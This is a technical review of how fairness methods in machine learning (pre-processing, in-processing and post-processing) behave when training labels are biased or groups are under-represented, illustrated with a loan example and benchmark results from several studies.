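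Reweighing also gives B that two-to-one ratio on this data, and Agarwal and colleagues note that a grid search for equalized odds can arrive at the same weights. The ratio is enough when applicants are only good or poor. If chances of repaying vary continuously, with the same spread in both groups, the ratio leaves B with a threshold of 67%, while equal opportunity or demographic parity would give both groups a threshold of 62.5%. Equalized odds therefore rejects more of B than those two constraints do, but still far fewer than an unconstrained learner that can identify B and rejects the whole group. Exponentiated gradient with equalized odds was among the most stable methods that Sharma and colleagues tested.

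### Grid search

Grid search penalizes errors and unfairness in the same way, but it tries a grid of fixed penalty weights instead of adjusting them through a game. It trains one classifier at each grid point and keeps the one with the preferred balance of error and unfairness. The result is a single deterministic model, which is easier to explain to an applicant than a randomized one. With two groups, demographic parity needs a one-dimensional grid and equalized odds a two-dimensional one. With four groups, the grids have three and six dimensions, which Agarwal and colleagues consider computationally impractical.

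A single model can't randomize its decisions about A, so it can't reproduce the mixture above. On the mislabelled loan data, the best rules leave a 20-point gap in recorded false positive rates, and rejecting everybody leaves none. Grid search selects between them based on how the developer weighs errors against gaps, so a developer who insists on a small gap could end up with a useless model that rejects everybody. Akpinar and colleagues used grid search for their in-processing experiments, so their poor results for equalized odds under unequal label noise come from this version.

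### The prejudice remover

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, add a penalty to logistic regression instead of setting a limit. The penalty is the mutual information between the prediction and the group, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other:

sum over labels y and groups s of P(y, s) × ln( P(y, s) / (P(y) × P(s)) )

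Training minimizes the usual loss plus this penalty times a weight the developer chooses. The penalty's probabilities are the model's predictions averaged within each group, so it doesn't use the recorded labels. It is a soft form of demographic parity.

The penalty is therefore still correct under label bias, because a model that predicted everyone's true chance of repaying would average 50% in both groups and incur no penalty. But the loss still rewards agreement with the wrong labels. With nu = 0.5, a model fitted to those labels predicts 40% for B's good applicants and 10% for its poor ones, an average of 25%. The penalty moves predictions in the right direction, raising B's and lowering A's, but B's good applicants get no loans until their predictions pass 50%. Whether that happens depends on the penalty's strength, and the developer has no correct labels to tune it with.

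Missing repayers distort the penalty. With beta_pos = 0.5, a model that predicts each person's true chance of repaying averages only 44% among B's remaining members, so training pushes it to overestimate their chances. The push is weak at first. Mutual information grows roughly with the square of the gap, so the penalty for this 6-point gap is about a twentieth of that for the 25-point gap in the mislabelled data.

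Equal average predictions also don't guarantee equal approval rates. If everyone in B had a prediction of 40%, while half of A had 80% and half had 0%, the averages would match but nobody in B would get a loan. Sharma and colleagues found this method unstable, even when they scored it on demographic parity.

Kamishima and colleagues grouped both kinds of data bias, unfair sampling and unfair labelling, under the name "negative legacy". They did not address them because they are hard to detect and correct without extra information.

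*MIFair* (2026) extends the penalty to other fairness criteria. With a criterion such as equalized odds, the penalty has to compare people who share a recorded label, so it no longer protects against label bias.

### GerryFair

A classifier can look fair to each group separately and still be unfair to people who belong to a particular combination of groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that approves only black men and white women. It approves half of each race and half of each sex, but no black women. The paper's method, known in toolkits as GerryFair, protects every subgroup that a simple rule over the protected attributes can define.

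It is also a game. An auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst violation, and a learner retrains with a price on that violation. In the false-positive version, the limit on each subgroup is

(share of the data that is in the subgroup and recorded negative) × |subgroup's false positive rate − overall false positive rate| ≤ tolerance

The penalty applies only to people with a negative recorded label, including repayers whom label bias has mislabelled. In the loan example with nu = 0.5, the best rules have a measured false positive rate of 40% in B and 30% overall. If the model instead rejects everyone in B, the rates are 0% and 10%. B's rate is 10 points from the overall rate in both cases, so the auditor measures the same unfairness whether the model treats B correctly or rejects all of B. A learner that can identify B and must close the gap completely ends up halfway between these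 two outcomes, approving half of B's good applicants. B's true positive rate is then 40%, against 80% in A. Equalized odds would have prevented this because it also compares true positive rates, which the false-positive version of GerryFair does not do.

Blum and Stangl's favourable result is for equal true positive rates, so it doesn't apply to the constraint that Kearns and colleagues call "equal opportunity", which equalises false positive rates. The effect of label bias also depends on which outcome is coded as positive. If default were the positive label, the constraint would compare across groups how often the model wrongly rejects recorded repayers, and this kind of label bias would not distort it.

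Under-representation leaves each subgroup's false positive rate correct, but it loosens the limit on how far that rate may differ from the overall rate, because the limit weights each subgroup's difference by the subgroup's size. With a tolerance of 0.01 and complete data, B's false positive rate may differ from the overall rate by up to 5 points. If nine tenths of B are missing regardless of label, it may differ by up to 32 points.

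### Constraints on noisy labels can do harm

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, warned early that a fairness constraint can make a classifier worse when one group's labels contain more errors. They flipped 30% of women's labels in the Adult dataset, in both directions, left men's labels unchanged, and used Agarwal and colleagues' method to equalize true positive rates. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 73.0% for men and from 91.6% to 88.3% for women, and the false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%.

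This doesn't contradict Blum and Stangl's result for equal opportunity, because Wang and colleagues also changed negative labels to positive, which distorts the true positive rate.

Their remedy is to correct the training loss using the noise rates, meaning the probability that each kind of true label gets flipped in each group. For the label bias in the loan example, the corrected loss counts each recorded repayer in B as much as

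(1 + nu) / (1 − nu)

recorded defaulters. With nu = 0.5 the factor is 3, which restores B's threshold to 50%. But if the labels were correct and the developer assumed nu = 0.5, the lender would approve members of B with a 25% chance of repaying.

A second remedy, peer loss, needs only the sum of a group's two noise rates. It subtracts the loss from scoring each prediction against a randomly chosen person's label, so a model can't lower its total loss just by predicting whichever label is common.

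Wang and colleagues also correct the fairness constraint, but their formula assumes that the prediction doesn't depend on the true label once the recorded label is known. That is false in the loan example, where the classifier approves 80% of the repayers among B's recorded defaulters but only 20% of the real defaulters. The formula would put B's true positive rate at 60% instead of 80% and leave the false positive rate at 40%. A correct adjustment is simple if nu is known. With nu = 0.5, the 100 recorded repayers imply 100 mislabelled ones, of whom the classifier approves 80. Removing these 100 people from the recorded defaulters leaves 200 real defaulters, 40 of them approved, which gives a false positive rate of 20%.

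The corrections often helped in experiments with injected noise. The table gives the largest gap in true or false positive rates, with accuracy in brackets, both measured on test labels without injected noise.

| Dataset | No correction | Corrected loss, true noise rates | Corrected loss, estimated rates | Peer loss, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.4% (76.1%) | 1.5% (81.2%) | 1.4% (76.0%) | 1.7% (75.1%) |
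| COMPAS, four groups | 12.9% (53.7%) | 0.9% (65.7%) | 2.5% (58.8%) | 1.4% (57.6%) |
| German | 2.7% (70.5%) | 11.8% (68.5%) | 11.1% (71.5%) | 1.6% (70.5%) |

With estimated rates, the methods still narrowed the gaps on Adult and COMPAS, but most or all of the gain in accuracy disappeared. The corrected loss failed on German, which has only 1,000 people. On Adult's original labels, with no injected noise, it lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and widened the gap from 0.5% to 3.5%.

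### What if nobody knows the noise rates?

Wang and colleagues estimated the noise rates with confident learning, which trains a model on the recorded labels, then counts people whose recorded label disagrees with a confident prediction. This method can mistake a surprising outcome for a wrong label. In group A of the loan example, every label is correct, but 20% of good applicants default and 20% of poor ones repay. Confident learning would estimate noise rates of 20% in both directions.

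A recorded repayment rate of 40% among B's best applicants fits both nu = 0.5 and correct labels. Any technique for estimating nu therefore has to assume something more, for instance that some applicants in B were certain to repay.

*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) gives a way to estimate noise rates from noisy samples alone, with guarantees, provided that the noise depends only on the true label. A developer could in principle apply the method to each group separately. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) state in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that the rates can't be identified without further assumptions if the noise also varies with a person's features. They assume that similar people have similar noise rates. This allows for a labeller who is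 harsher on group B's borderline applicants, but it doesn't show whether the labeller is harsh or the applicants are worse.

Other researchers try to repair the labels directly. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) combines the model's confidence, the labels of similar people and an incentive towards demographic parity. It reports better trade-offs between fairness and performance than an earlier label-correction method, especially when there is a lot of noise. The parity incentive has the same weakness as reweighing, since it can change correct labels when base rates really differ.

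*ProbLog4Fairness* has the developer write down how they think the bias arose, then trains the model to predict the unbiased label instead of imposing parity. This makes the assumption visible, but the result still depends on the assumption being right. Parikh and colleagues use confident learning only to diagnose whether label errors in image outlines are skewed in a particular direction for one group.

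The more dependable option is to obtain some correct labels. Kamishima and colleagues suggested in 2012 that a small, fairly labelled dataset could help. Sulaiman and Roy describe a 2023 method by Tjandra and Wiens in which a clinician checks a small part of the medical records, and the model uses those records to learn where the other labels are likely to be wrong. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, also use a small trusted dataset, to decide how much each training example should count. But they also assume that neither the features nor the outcomes in the trusted data are related to the group. A random sample of loan applicants with correct labels would violate this assumption if, say, incomes differed between A and B.

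## How do post-processing methods respond to biased data?

Biased data can affect a post-processed model's decisions in two ways. The model may have learned its scores from biased records, and the developer may tune the adjustment on biased records. A bank that buys its model can change how the adjustment is tuned but not how the model learned its scores.

Sharma and colleagues tested three post-processing methods: equalized-odds post-processing, calibrated equalized odds and the reject-option classifier. All three need each applicant's group at decision time, but they differ in what they estimate from labelled data.

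### Equalized odds by random flips or cut-offs

Hardt and colleagues' method has one version for scores and another for yes-or-no predictions. The yes-or-no version sets two probabilities for each group: the chance of approving someone the model approved, and the chance of approving someone it rejected. With two groups, a linear program (a standard optimization technique) finds the four probabilities that equalize the true and false positive rates with the fewest errors. To set them, the developer needs only the number of people by group, prediction and recorded label. Each later decision requires only the model's prediction and the applicant's group.

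In the report's first loan example, the model's true positive rate was 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and its false positive rate was 20% in A and 10% in B. The best solution cancels 22% of A's approvals at random and approves 6% of the people in B whom the model rejected. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 62.5% and a false positive rate of 15.6%. The expected number of errors rises from 220 to about 266 per 1,000 applicants.

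The version for scores gives each group its own cut-off. Equalized odds may also require choosing randomly between two cut-offs, because there may be no pair of fixed cut-offs that equalizes both error rates across groups. Equal opportunity needs no randomness. Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer implements the version for scores, while AI Fairness 360, the toolkit that Sharma and colleagues used, implements the version that randomly flips predictions.

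### Tuning on wrong labels

Suppose the bank's model stays fixed and only the tuning data is biased. The linear program uses that data to estimate each group's true and false positive rates, which determine the constraint. It also uses the data to estimate the numbers of repayers and defaulters, which determine how much each kind of error counts.

After half of B's repayers are removed at random, the model still approves 60% of the remaining repayers and 10% of the defaulters. Errors about repayers count for slightly less in total, but the best solution stays the same. In this example, that is true for any beta_pos and beta_neg above zero, given enough data.

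Flipping labels records some repayers as defaulters. With nu = 0.5, B's recorded defaulters consist of 200 real defaulters, of whom the model approves 20, and 100 repayers, of whom it approves 60. The measured false positive rate is therefore 80/300, or 27%, instead of the true 10%.

| Tuning data | A: approvals cancelled | A: rejections overturned | B: rejections overturned | A: real true / false positive rate | B: real true / false positive rate |
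|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 0% | 6% | 62.5% / 15.6% | 62.5% / 15.6% |
| beta_pos = 0.5 | 22% | 0% | 6% | 62.5% / 15.6% | 62.5% / 15.6% |
| nu = 0.5 | 29% | 16% | 0% | 60% / 27% | 60% / 10% |

With the wrong labels, group B gets no extra loans. The bank makes random mistakes about group A until A's false positive rate matches the incorrect rate recorded for B, which raises its errors in A from 120 to 200. Once nu passes about 0.77, rejecting everyone in both groups becomes the solution with the fewest recorded errors.

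Tuning for equal opportunity avoids the false constraint, but Liao and Naghizadeh showed that the cut-offs can still be too high for both groups.

### Scores learned from biased data

Now suppose the bank also trained the model on the mislabelled records. With nu = 0.5, a learner that can identify members of B rejects them all. Random flips can't repair this, because the predictions no longer distinguish between members of B. The method can only approve them at random, and equalized odds then requires equally uninformative decisions about A. Even with correct tuning labels, every solution would get half of the decisions wrong.

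The model's scores are still useful. In the simplified population with only good and poor applicants, B's good applicants score 40% and its poor ones 10%, so any cut-off for B between those values restores the best rule. Sharma and Deshpande proved that neither bias changes the order in which a learner ranks members of B, if it can identify the group. This may help explain why Akpinar and colleagues found that cut-offs did about as well as in-processing when a group was under-represented.

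If the learner has only proxies for the group, label bias can also change the order. Take two members of B, and suppose that people with the same features are equally likely to repay in either group. One has an 80% chance of repaying and features that make membership of B 90% likely. With nu = 0.5, that person's score is

0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = 44%

The other has only a 60% chance of repaying, but features that make membership of B 10% likely. Their score is

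0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 57%

No cut-off for B can approve the better applicant without also approving the worse one.

### Calibrated equalized odds

A calibrated score can be read as a probability, so 60% of people with a score of 60% repay. When base rates differ between two groups, a score can be calibrated in both and satisfy equalized odds only if it predicts perfectly. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) therefore keeps calibration and equalizes only one measure of error between the groups, such as the average of 1 minus the score among repayers, a version of the false negative rate for scores.

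Their method leaves the worse-served group's scores alone and makes the other group's less informative. It replaces a random share, alpha, of the better-served group's scores with that group's base rate:

alpha = (worse-served group's cost − better-served group's cost) / (cost of giving everyone in the better-served group the base rate − better-served group's cost)

All of these quantities come from labelled data. If neither group's scores can be improved, no other calibrated method can satisfy the constraint with lower error rates. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless found the solution troubling, because it achieves equality by making predictions worse for randomly chosen people. Sometimes no solution exists. In their COMPAS experiment, matching the false positive rates would have required predictions for white defendants that were worse than predicting the group's base rate for everyone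 in it.

Under-representation distorts this method, although it does not distort ordinary equalized odds. With correct data, good and poor applicants in both groups have scores of 80% and 20%, the cost is 0.32 in each group, and the method replaces no scores (alpha is zero). With beta_pos = 0.5, a model calibrated to the biased records gives B's good and poor applicants scores of 67% and 11%. B's cost rises to 0.44, so B appears worse served, and the method replaces 69% of A's scores with a score of 50%. This happens because calibration ties B's scores to its base rate, which the missing repayers have lowered.

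With nu = 0.5, group B's measured cost is 0.66. Giving everyone in group A the base rate would raise A's cost only to 0.50, so the method has no solution.

### The reject-option rule

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang introduced the reject-option classifier in 2012. It changes decisions only near the boundary, where the model is least certain. The developer chooses a value theta between 50% and 100%. Everyone in B with a score between 1 − theta and theta gets the favourable decision, and everyone in A in that range gets the unfavourable one. This makes the cut-off theta for A and 1 − theta for B.

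The rule itself uses no labels, but choosing theta may involve them. A developer can choose it without labels, either as a matter of policy or by widening the range until approval rates match. AI Fairness 360 instead searches for the setting with the best balanced accuracy within a fairness limit. Balanced accuracy is calculated from labels, so wrong labels can influence the choice.

The rule has to move both cut-offs by the same amount. With nu = 0.5, someone in B with a 50% chance of repaying has a score of 25%. Setting theta to 75% would lower B's cut-off to 25% and treat that person correctly, but it would also raise A's cut-off to 75%. The bank would then reject members of A with a 70% chance of repaying, whose scores were accurate. With half of B's repayers missing, the same correction puts A's cut-off at 67%. If B's defaulters are missing instead, B's scores are already too high, and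 the rule adds to the error.

### What a small clean tuning set would repair

A bank could collect correct outcomes for a few hundred applicants and use them only for tuning. In Stanley and colleagues' mammography experiment, choosing the cut-off with correct labels prevented most of the harm to the largest group.

But small samples are noisy, a problem Hardt and colleagues set aside by assuming that the developer knows the rates. A representative sample of 200 applicants would include about 40 defaulters from B, so an estimate of B's 10% false positive rate would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With nu = 0.5, the estimate from the biased records is off by 17 points, so the representative sample is more reliable. With nu = 0.1, the biased estimate is off by only about 5 points, and a large biased dataset might be more accurate than the small sample.

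Clean tuning data can't restore information the model has lost. It doesn't help if the bank receives only yes-or-no predictions and the model rejects every applicant from B, or if proxies have led the model to rank B's applicants in the wrong order.

Hardt and colleagues give a limit on the damage from poor scores. If the developer tunes on the true distribution, the loss exceeds that of the best equalized-odds classifier by at most

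2√2 × d

for losses between 0 and 1. Here d compares the model's scores with the ideal ones. It is the largest difference, for any group, true label and cut-off, in the share of people above the cut-off.

This guarantee can be much too pessimistic under label bias. With nu = 0.5, 80% of B's repayers have an ideal score above 50%, but none has a biased score that high. So d is at least 0.8 and the limit is above 2.2, which is uninformative. Yet a cut-off between 10% and 40% on the biased score recovers the best rule for B, because the biased scores are still in the right order.

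### Searching for datasets on which a method fails

Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested whether post-processing has the same effect on datasets that closely resemble each other. They started from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which features influence which. Data alone often can't determine an arrow's direction. In Adult, for example, one arrow could run from gender to occupation or the other way, and each choice gives a different graph that is equally compatible with the data.

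The researchers estimated the strength of each arrow and drew 1,000 versions of every graph. They used these to generate artificial datasets, keeping a record only if it was close enough to one of 100 clusters in the original data. They then searched for two neighbouring datasets on which a fairness practice had conflicting effects. The search ran for up to four hours, with a tolerance of 0.05 for lost accuracy or F1 score (a measure that combines precision and the true positive rate). They repeated the experiments 30 times.

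The study tested post-processing methods on five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, Law School (first-year success), Student (passing a course) and Heart (heart disease). It combined each dataset with logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines, giving 15 cases. The threshold optimizer was robust in 5 cases, and the calibrated equalized odds method was robust in 2.

The table gives the change in the equal-opportunity gap for logistic regression on the two neighbouring datasets. A positive number means the gap widened.

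| Dataset | Threshold optimizer | Calibrated equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | +0.27 and −0.10 | +0.07 and −0.12 |
| COMPAS | +0.03 and −0.08 | +0.21 and −0.03 |
| Law School | +0.11 and +0.06 | −0.01 and −0.11 |
| Student | +0.02 and −0.02 | +0.05 and −0.04 |
| Heart | +0.25 and +0.03 | +0.02 and −0.03 |

The threshold optimizer was robust on Student with all three learners, and calibrated equalized odds was robust on Heart with logistic regression. Monjezi and colleagues don't say how much fairness can change before a case stops counting as robust, but in the cases they call robust, the gap changed by no more than 0.03. A method can therefore count as robust while barely changing the gap. Some failures also lowered the F1 score by far more than the stated tolerance. When the threshold optimizer widened the gap on Adult by 0.27, the F1 score fell by 0.34.

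Unlike bias injection, this test doesn't remove members of one group or flip their labels. It also has no unbiased original for comparison, so the results can't show whether a method recovers correct decisions. The test searches for the worst pair of datasets, whereas Sharma and colleagues measured performance at fixed levels of bias, so a method could fail this test and still be stable under injected bias. The artificial data depends on linear models and on the assumption that no hidden factor influences several features at once.

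The results do show that a developer can't safely infer from one dataset that post-processing will narrow the gap on a similar one.

### Eight evaluations of one method

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to up to three models in each of eight evaluations, for 21 combinations of model and evaluation. The evaluations ranged from criminal justice to farm lending, and two used the same law-school data. Tuning for demographic parity narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations where it started above 0.2 and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 0.05.

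Narla did not inject bias into the data. The study's "drift" test moves the fairness score itself back towards its original value instead of changing the data, so it tests a monitoring tool and not how the method responds to a shift. Two of the study's other checks are still relevant to biased data.

The gap was the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, so a very small group could determine it. The COMPAS test set had only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the method narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 combinations. Under-representation creates more groups this small, which makes it harder to tell whether an adjustment has worked.

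The other check concerns tuning on the training data, which Narla did in the main experiments. On the Student dataset, a random forest memorized the training data and classified every record in it correctly. The adjustment then widened the model's gap on new records from 0.235 to 0.363. Choosing the cut-offs on held-out records instead reduced the gap to 0.007. Label bias would make this mistake harder to notice. A model that had memorized the wrong labels would appear to have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so equalized-odds tuning would have nothing to correct.

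Narla recommends checking the initial gap before applying the method, with 0.2 as a rough guide. This is sensible if the data is sound, but the gap can arise because people are missing from the data. In the loan example, a classifier that treats both groups identically appears to have a demographic parity gap above 0.2 once more than four fifths of B's repayers are missing.

Narrowing the gap between groups can also hide a change that affects every group. In consumer lending, one model flagged the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the highest-income quarter. After adjustment with ThresholdOptimizer, it flagged every income quarter at nearly the same rate, about 40%, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. This was partly because ThresholdOptimizer was set to maximize balanced accuracy, and the original model was not.

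### The case for post-processing a strong model

The best evidence for post-processing comes from Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained about 11,000 models across 11 evaluation settings and six datasets, most of them large collections of US census data. Each main experiment used 1,000 models, with 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learners and fairness methods. The fairness methods included correlation removal, exponentiated gradient and grid search.

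Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing. Studies often required it to equalize error rates across groups exactly while allowing other methods some difference, and they sometimes gave the other methods a better underlying model. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that lets post-processing leave a chosen difference in error rates. They also "unprocessed" every model to show how good its underlying scores were, choosing the group cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy with no fairness constraint.

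Cruz and Hardt then picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and adjusted its cut-offs to meet different levels of equalized odds. This model matched or beat all the others at every level of unfairness, within the margin of error. It always used gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. On three of the five census tasks, it had also been trained with a fairness method, which they attribute to better scores. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary version.

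The result supports the suspicion that post-processing did worse than in-processing in some of Akpinar and colleagues' simulations because it had to satisfy the constraint exactly. Strict equalized odds can force the bank to randomize decisions about every group except the worst-served one. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, allowing a 5-point gap between groups removed the need to randomize.

However, Cruz and Hardt treated the recorded labels as correct in training, tuning and testing, and left out COMPAS partly because of known measurement problems. Their findings therefore show that group-specific cut-offs can make good use of strong scores, but not that a developer with biased labels would find the right cut-offs. The first result should hold under either bias if the model can identify the group. But if some repayers in B were mislabelled, the same procedure would try to equalise false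 positive rates calculated from the wrong labels, and it would appear to succeed on test data with the same errors.

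## Which methods held up when tested side by side?

Sharma and colleagues trained nine fairness methods on increasingly biased data and found that the results of reweighing, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient changed the least. They presented the experiment at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, and *On Testing and Comparing Fair classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Shah, 2023) describes it in more detail. The numbers below come from Sharma's doctoral thesis, *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions* (2026), which covers the same experiment. They support part of this finding, but they also show that a method's results can be steady without being accurate or fair.

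### The experiment

Of the nine methods, two are pre-processing (reweighing and adaptive reweighing), four are in-processing (exponentiated gradient, grid search, the prejudice remover and GerryFair), and three are post-processing (equalized odds, calibrated equalized odds and the reject-option rule). The base classifier was either logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, which fits the flat boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The prejudice remover and GerryFair work only with logistic regression.

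| Dataset | People | Outcome to predict | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,000 | Income above $50,000 | Women and men |
| Bank Marketing | 41,000 | Opening a term deposit | People up to 25 and over 25 |
| COMPAS | 6,000 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit risk | Women and men |
| Synthetic | 25,000 | An artificial label | Two artificial groups |

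Across the 100 under-representation settings and ten label-bias settings, each method produced 550 models for each combination of dataset and base classifier, counting repetitions. The researchers ran adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient with an equalized odds constraint because Blum and Stangl's results suggested that equalized odds works better than demographic parity on biased data.

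The study left out some of the toolkit's methods because computing resources were limited or because the methods were extremely sensitive to their settings. The nine methods tested may therefore be more robust than the toolkit as a whole.

In theory, the stage at which a method acts need not matter. Suppose the best fair rule approves members of B whose chance of repaying is above 40%. A post-processing method can set that cut-off directly. An in-processing method can produce the same rule by setting a penalty of 0.6 for rejecting a repayer in B and 0.4 for approving a defaulter. A pre-processing method can do so by scaling the number of repayers in B's training data by 0.6 and the number of defaulters by 0.4. Sharma restates a proof of this equivalence, then uses the experiment to show that it does not hold in practice.

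### How each method scored

This table gives the equal-opportunity gap in percentage points, with logistic regression as the base classifier. The first number is the average over the 100 under-representation settings, and the second is the standard deviation.

| Method | COMPAS | Adult | German Credit | Bank | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 12.6 ± 2.4 | 13.4 ± 11.1 | 10.3 ± 11.0 | 12.0 ± 5.0 | 20.6 ± 10.7 |
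| Reweighing | 12.3 ± 3.7 | 10.9 ± 2.0 | 1.8 ± 0.9 | 8.8 ± 1.1 | 12.2 ± 3.3 |
| Adaptive reweighing | 1.8 ± 0.9 | 1.9 ± 1.1 | 2.3 ± 1.1 | 3.9 ± 3.1 | 8.6 ± 7.9 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 2.9 ± 2.2 | 1.6 ± 0.8 | 2.7 ± 1.4 | 3.0 ± 1.1 | 2.9 ± 1.1 |
| Grid search | 16.3 ± 9.6 | 16.9 ± 13.1 | 10.2 ± 10.5 | 25.5 ± 18.4 | 20.7 ± 14.9 |
| Prejudice remover | 24.6 ± 11.8 | 17.2 ± 13.5 | 11.2 ± 11.4 | 17.4 ± 17.5 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |
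| GerryFair | 9.7 ± 8.2 | 6.4 ± 8.7 | 2.4 ± 2.4 | 22.4 ± 23.8 | 35.4 ± 24.5 |
| Equalized odds | 4.4 ± 2.1 | 3.8 ± 2.0 | 7.4 ± 4.5 | 6.9 ± 2.7 | 2.5 ± 1.7 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 17.1 ± 9.2 | 8.8 ± 6.3 | 15.1 ± 12.4 | 9.9 ± 5.4 | 21.9 ± 11.0 |
| Reject option | 3.8 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 1.8 | 9.8 ± 5.1 | 11.8 ± 4.0 | 16.8 ± 4.3 |

The next table gives the average error rates in per cent.

| Method | COMPAS | Adult | German Credit | Bank | Synthetic |
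|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 32.4 | 15.6 | 23.5 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Reweighing | 32.7 | 16.0 | 23.4 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Adaptive reweighing | 39.0 | 15.6 | 23.6 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 33.3 | 16.6 | 23.9 | 11.7 | 7.6 |
| Grid search | 33.6 | 15.6 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Prejudice remover | 65.4 | 15.6 | 24.7 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| GerryFair | 41.0 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 11.7 | 9.9 |
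| Equalized odds | 37.0 | 18.4 | 31.8 | 22.7 | 19.2 |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 34.3 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 11.6 | 21.8 |
| Reject option | 41.5 | 19.9 | 31.2 | 39.4 | 7.5 |

**Exponentiated gradient** had the best overall record. Its average gap was 3 points or less on every dataset, and its error rate never exceeded plain logistic regression's by more than one point. It did less well with the support vector machine. On German Credit, its error rate with that model averaged 26.1%, compared with 23.5% for the plain version, and varied by 4.4 points.

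Adaptive reweighing was about as fair on three of the datasets. But on COMPAS its error rate was 6.6 points higher than plain logistic regression's, and on the synthetic data its gap varied a lot.

**Reweighing** reduced the gap's variability more than its average size. On Adult, the standard deviation of the gap fell from 11.1 points to 2.0, but the average fell only from 13.4 to 10.9. On COMPAS, reweighing changed almost nothing, and the gap varied slightly more than with plain logistic regression. Reweighing clearly improved fairness only on German Credit.

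**Equalized-odds post-processing** kept the gap small, but its error rate was 3 to 12 points higher than the plain model's and, on Bank, varied by 12.5 points between settings. Sharma describes its fairness as stable except on German Credit.

**Calibrated equalized odds** had a wider average gap than the plain model on three datasets. This fits the earlier loan example, where the method degraded accurate scores because repayers were missing.

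**The reject-option rule** narrowed the gap on COMPAS and Adult, but it got 39.4% of decisions wrong on Bank, compared with 11.6% for the plain model. When few people have positive labels, the toolkit's tuning for balanced accuracy favours approving many more people, so some of these errors would probably occur even without added bias.

**GerryFair** was erratic. On Adult, its error rate averaged 41.2% with a standard deviation of 28.7 points, so it must have been wrong more often than right in some settings. Sharma and colleagues report that its results on Adult fell outside the plotted range when high-income women were missing.

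**Grid search** had a wider average gap than plain logistic regression on four datasets, and the gap varied by about 10 to 18 points.

**The prejudice remover** had a wider average gap than the plain model on Adult, German Credit and Bank, and its gap on COMPAS was too large to fit on the plot. On the synthetic data, however, it was the most accurate method, possibly because it fits separate weights for each group. The synthetic features are centred on a different random point for each combination of group and label, so each group probably needs its own boundary.

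Sharma and colleagues also say that plain logistic regression was often fairer than the fairness methods. In the tables, it had the smaller average gap in 13 of 45 comparisons, all against grid search, the prejudice remover, GerryFair or calibrated equalized odds. They separately claim that logistic regression trained on the correct data often beats fairness methods trained on biased data. That comparison shows how much damage the bias does, but it doesn't help a developer who has only the biased data.

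### A steady method can still be useless

A classifier that gives everybody the same answer performs the same however biased its training data is. On German Credit, where 70% of people are good risks, approving everybody gives an error rate of 30% and no gap. Grid search with the support vector machine came close to those results, with an average error rate of 29.1% and a gap of 2.1 points. With logistic regression, equalized-odds post-processing and the reject-option rule both made more errors on this dataset than approving everybody would.

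The error rates on Bank are even less informative. Only about one customer in nine opens a term deposit, so predicting "no" for everybody is wrong roughly 11% of the time. Seven of the nine methods did no better than this, with average error rates between 11.6% and 12.0%. Grid search with the support vector machine had an 11.6% error rate and a gap of 0.3 points, as would be expected from a model that predicts "no" for almost everybody.

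The prejudice remover's error rate on COMPAS was too high to fit on the plot, but it varied by only 2.4 points. Reversing all of its predictions would have cut the error rate from 65.4% to 34.6%, close to the plain model's 32.4%. The most likely explanation is that the code swapped the favourable and unfavourable labels somewhere, so this error rate is poor evidence of harm from biased data. The gap, which varied by 11.8 points, is better evidence because reversing the predictions doesn't change its size.

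### What the averages mix together

The 100 under-representation settings can disadvantage or favor group B. In 45 of them, B loses a larger share of its positives than of its negatives, which raises the approval threshold for B if the learner can identify the group. In another 45, B loses a larger share of its negatives, which lowers the threshold. The two shares are equal in the remaining ten.

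The settings also differ greatly in severity. In 40 of them, B's threshold stays between 40% and 60%, so the bias changes few decisions. In 20, the threshold is at least 80% or at most 20%. A developer who suspects that many of B's positives are missing would want separate results for the settings where that is true. The average gap also doesn't distinguish settings where women have the higher true positive rate from settings where men do.

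Some methods were less fair than plain logistic regression even without added bias, and Sharma and colleagues attribute this to how the data was prepared. A wide average gap can therefore reflect a poor starting point. The standard deviation is a better guide to the effect of the added bias, although it also includes some chance variation, which matters most on German Credit, where the test data has only about 300 people.

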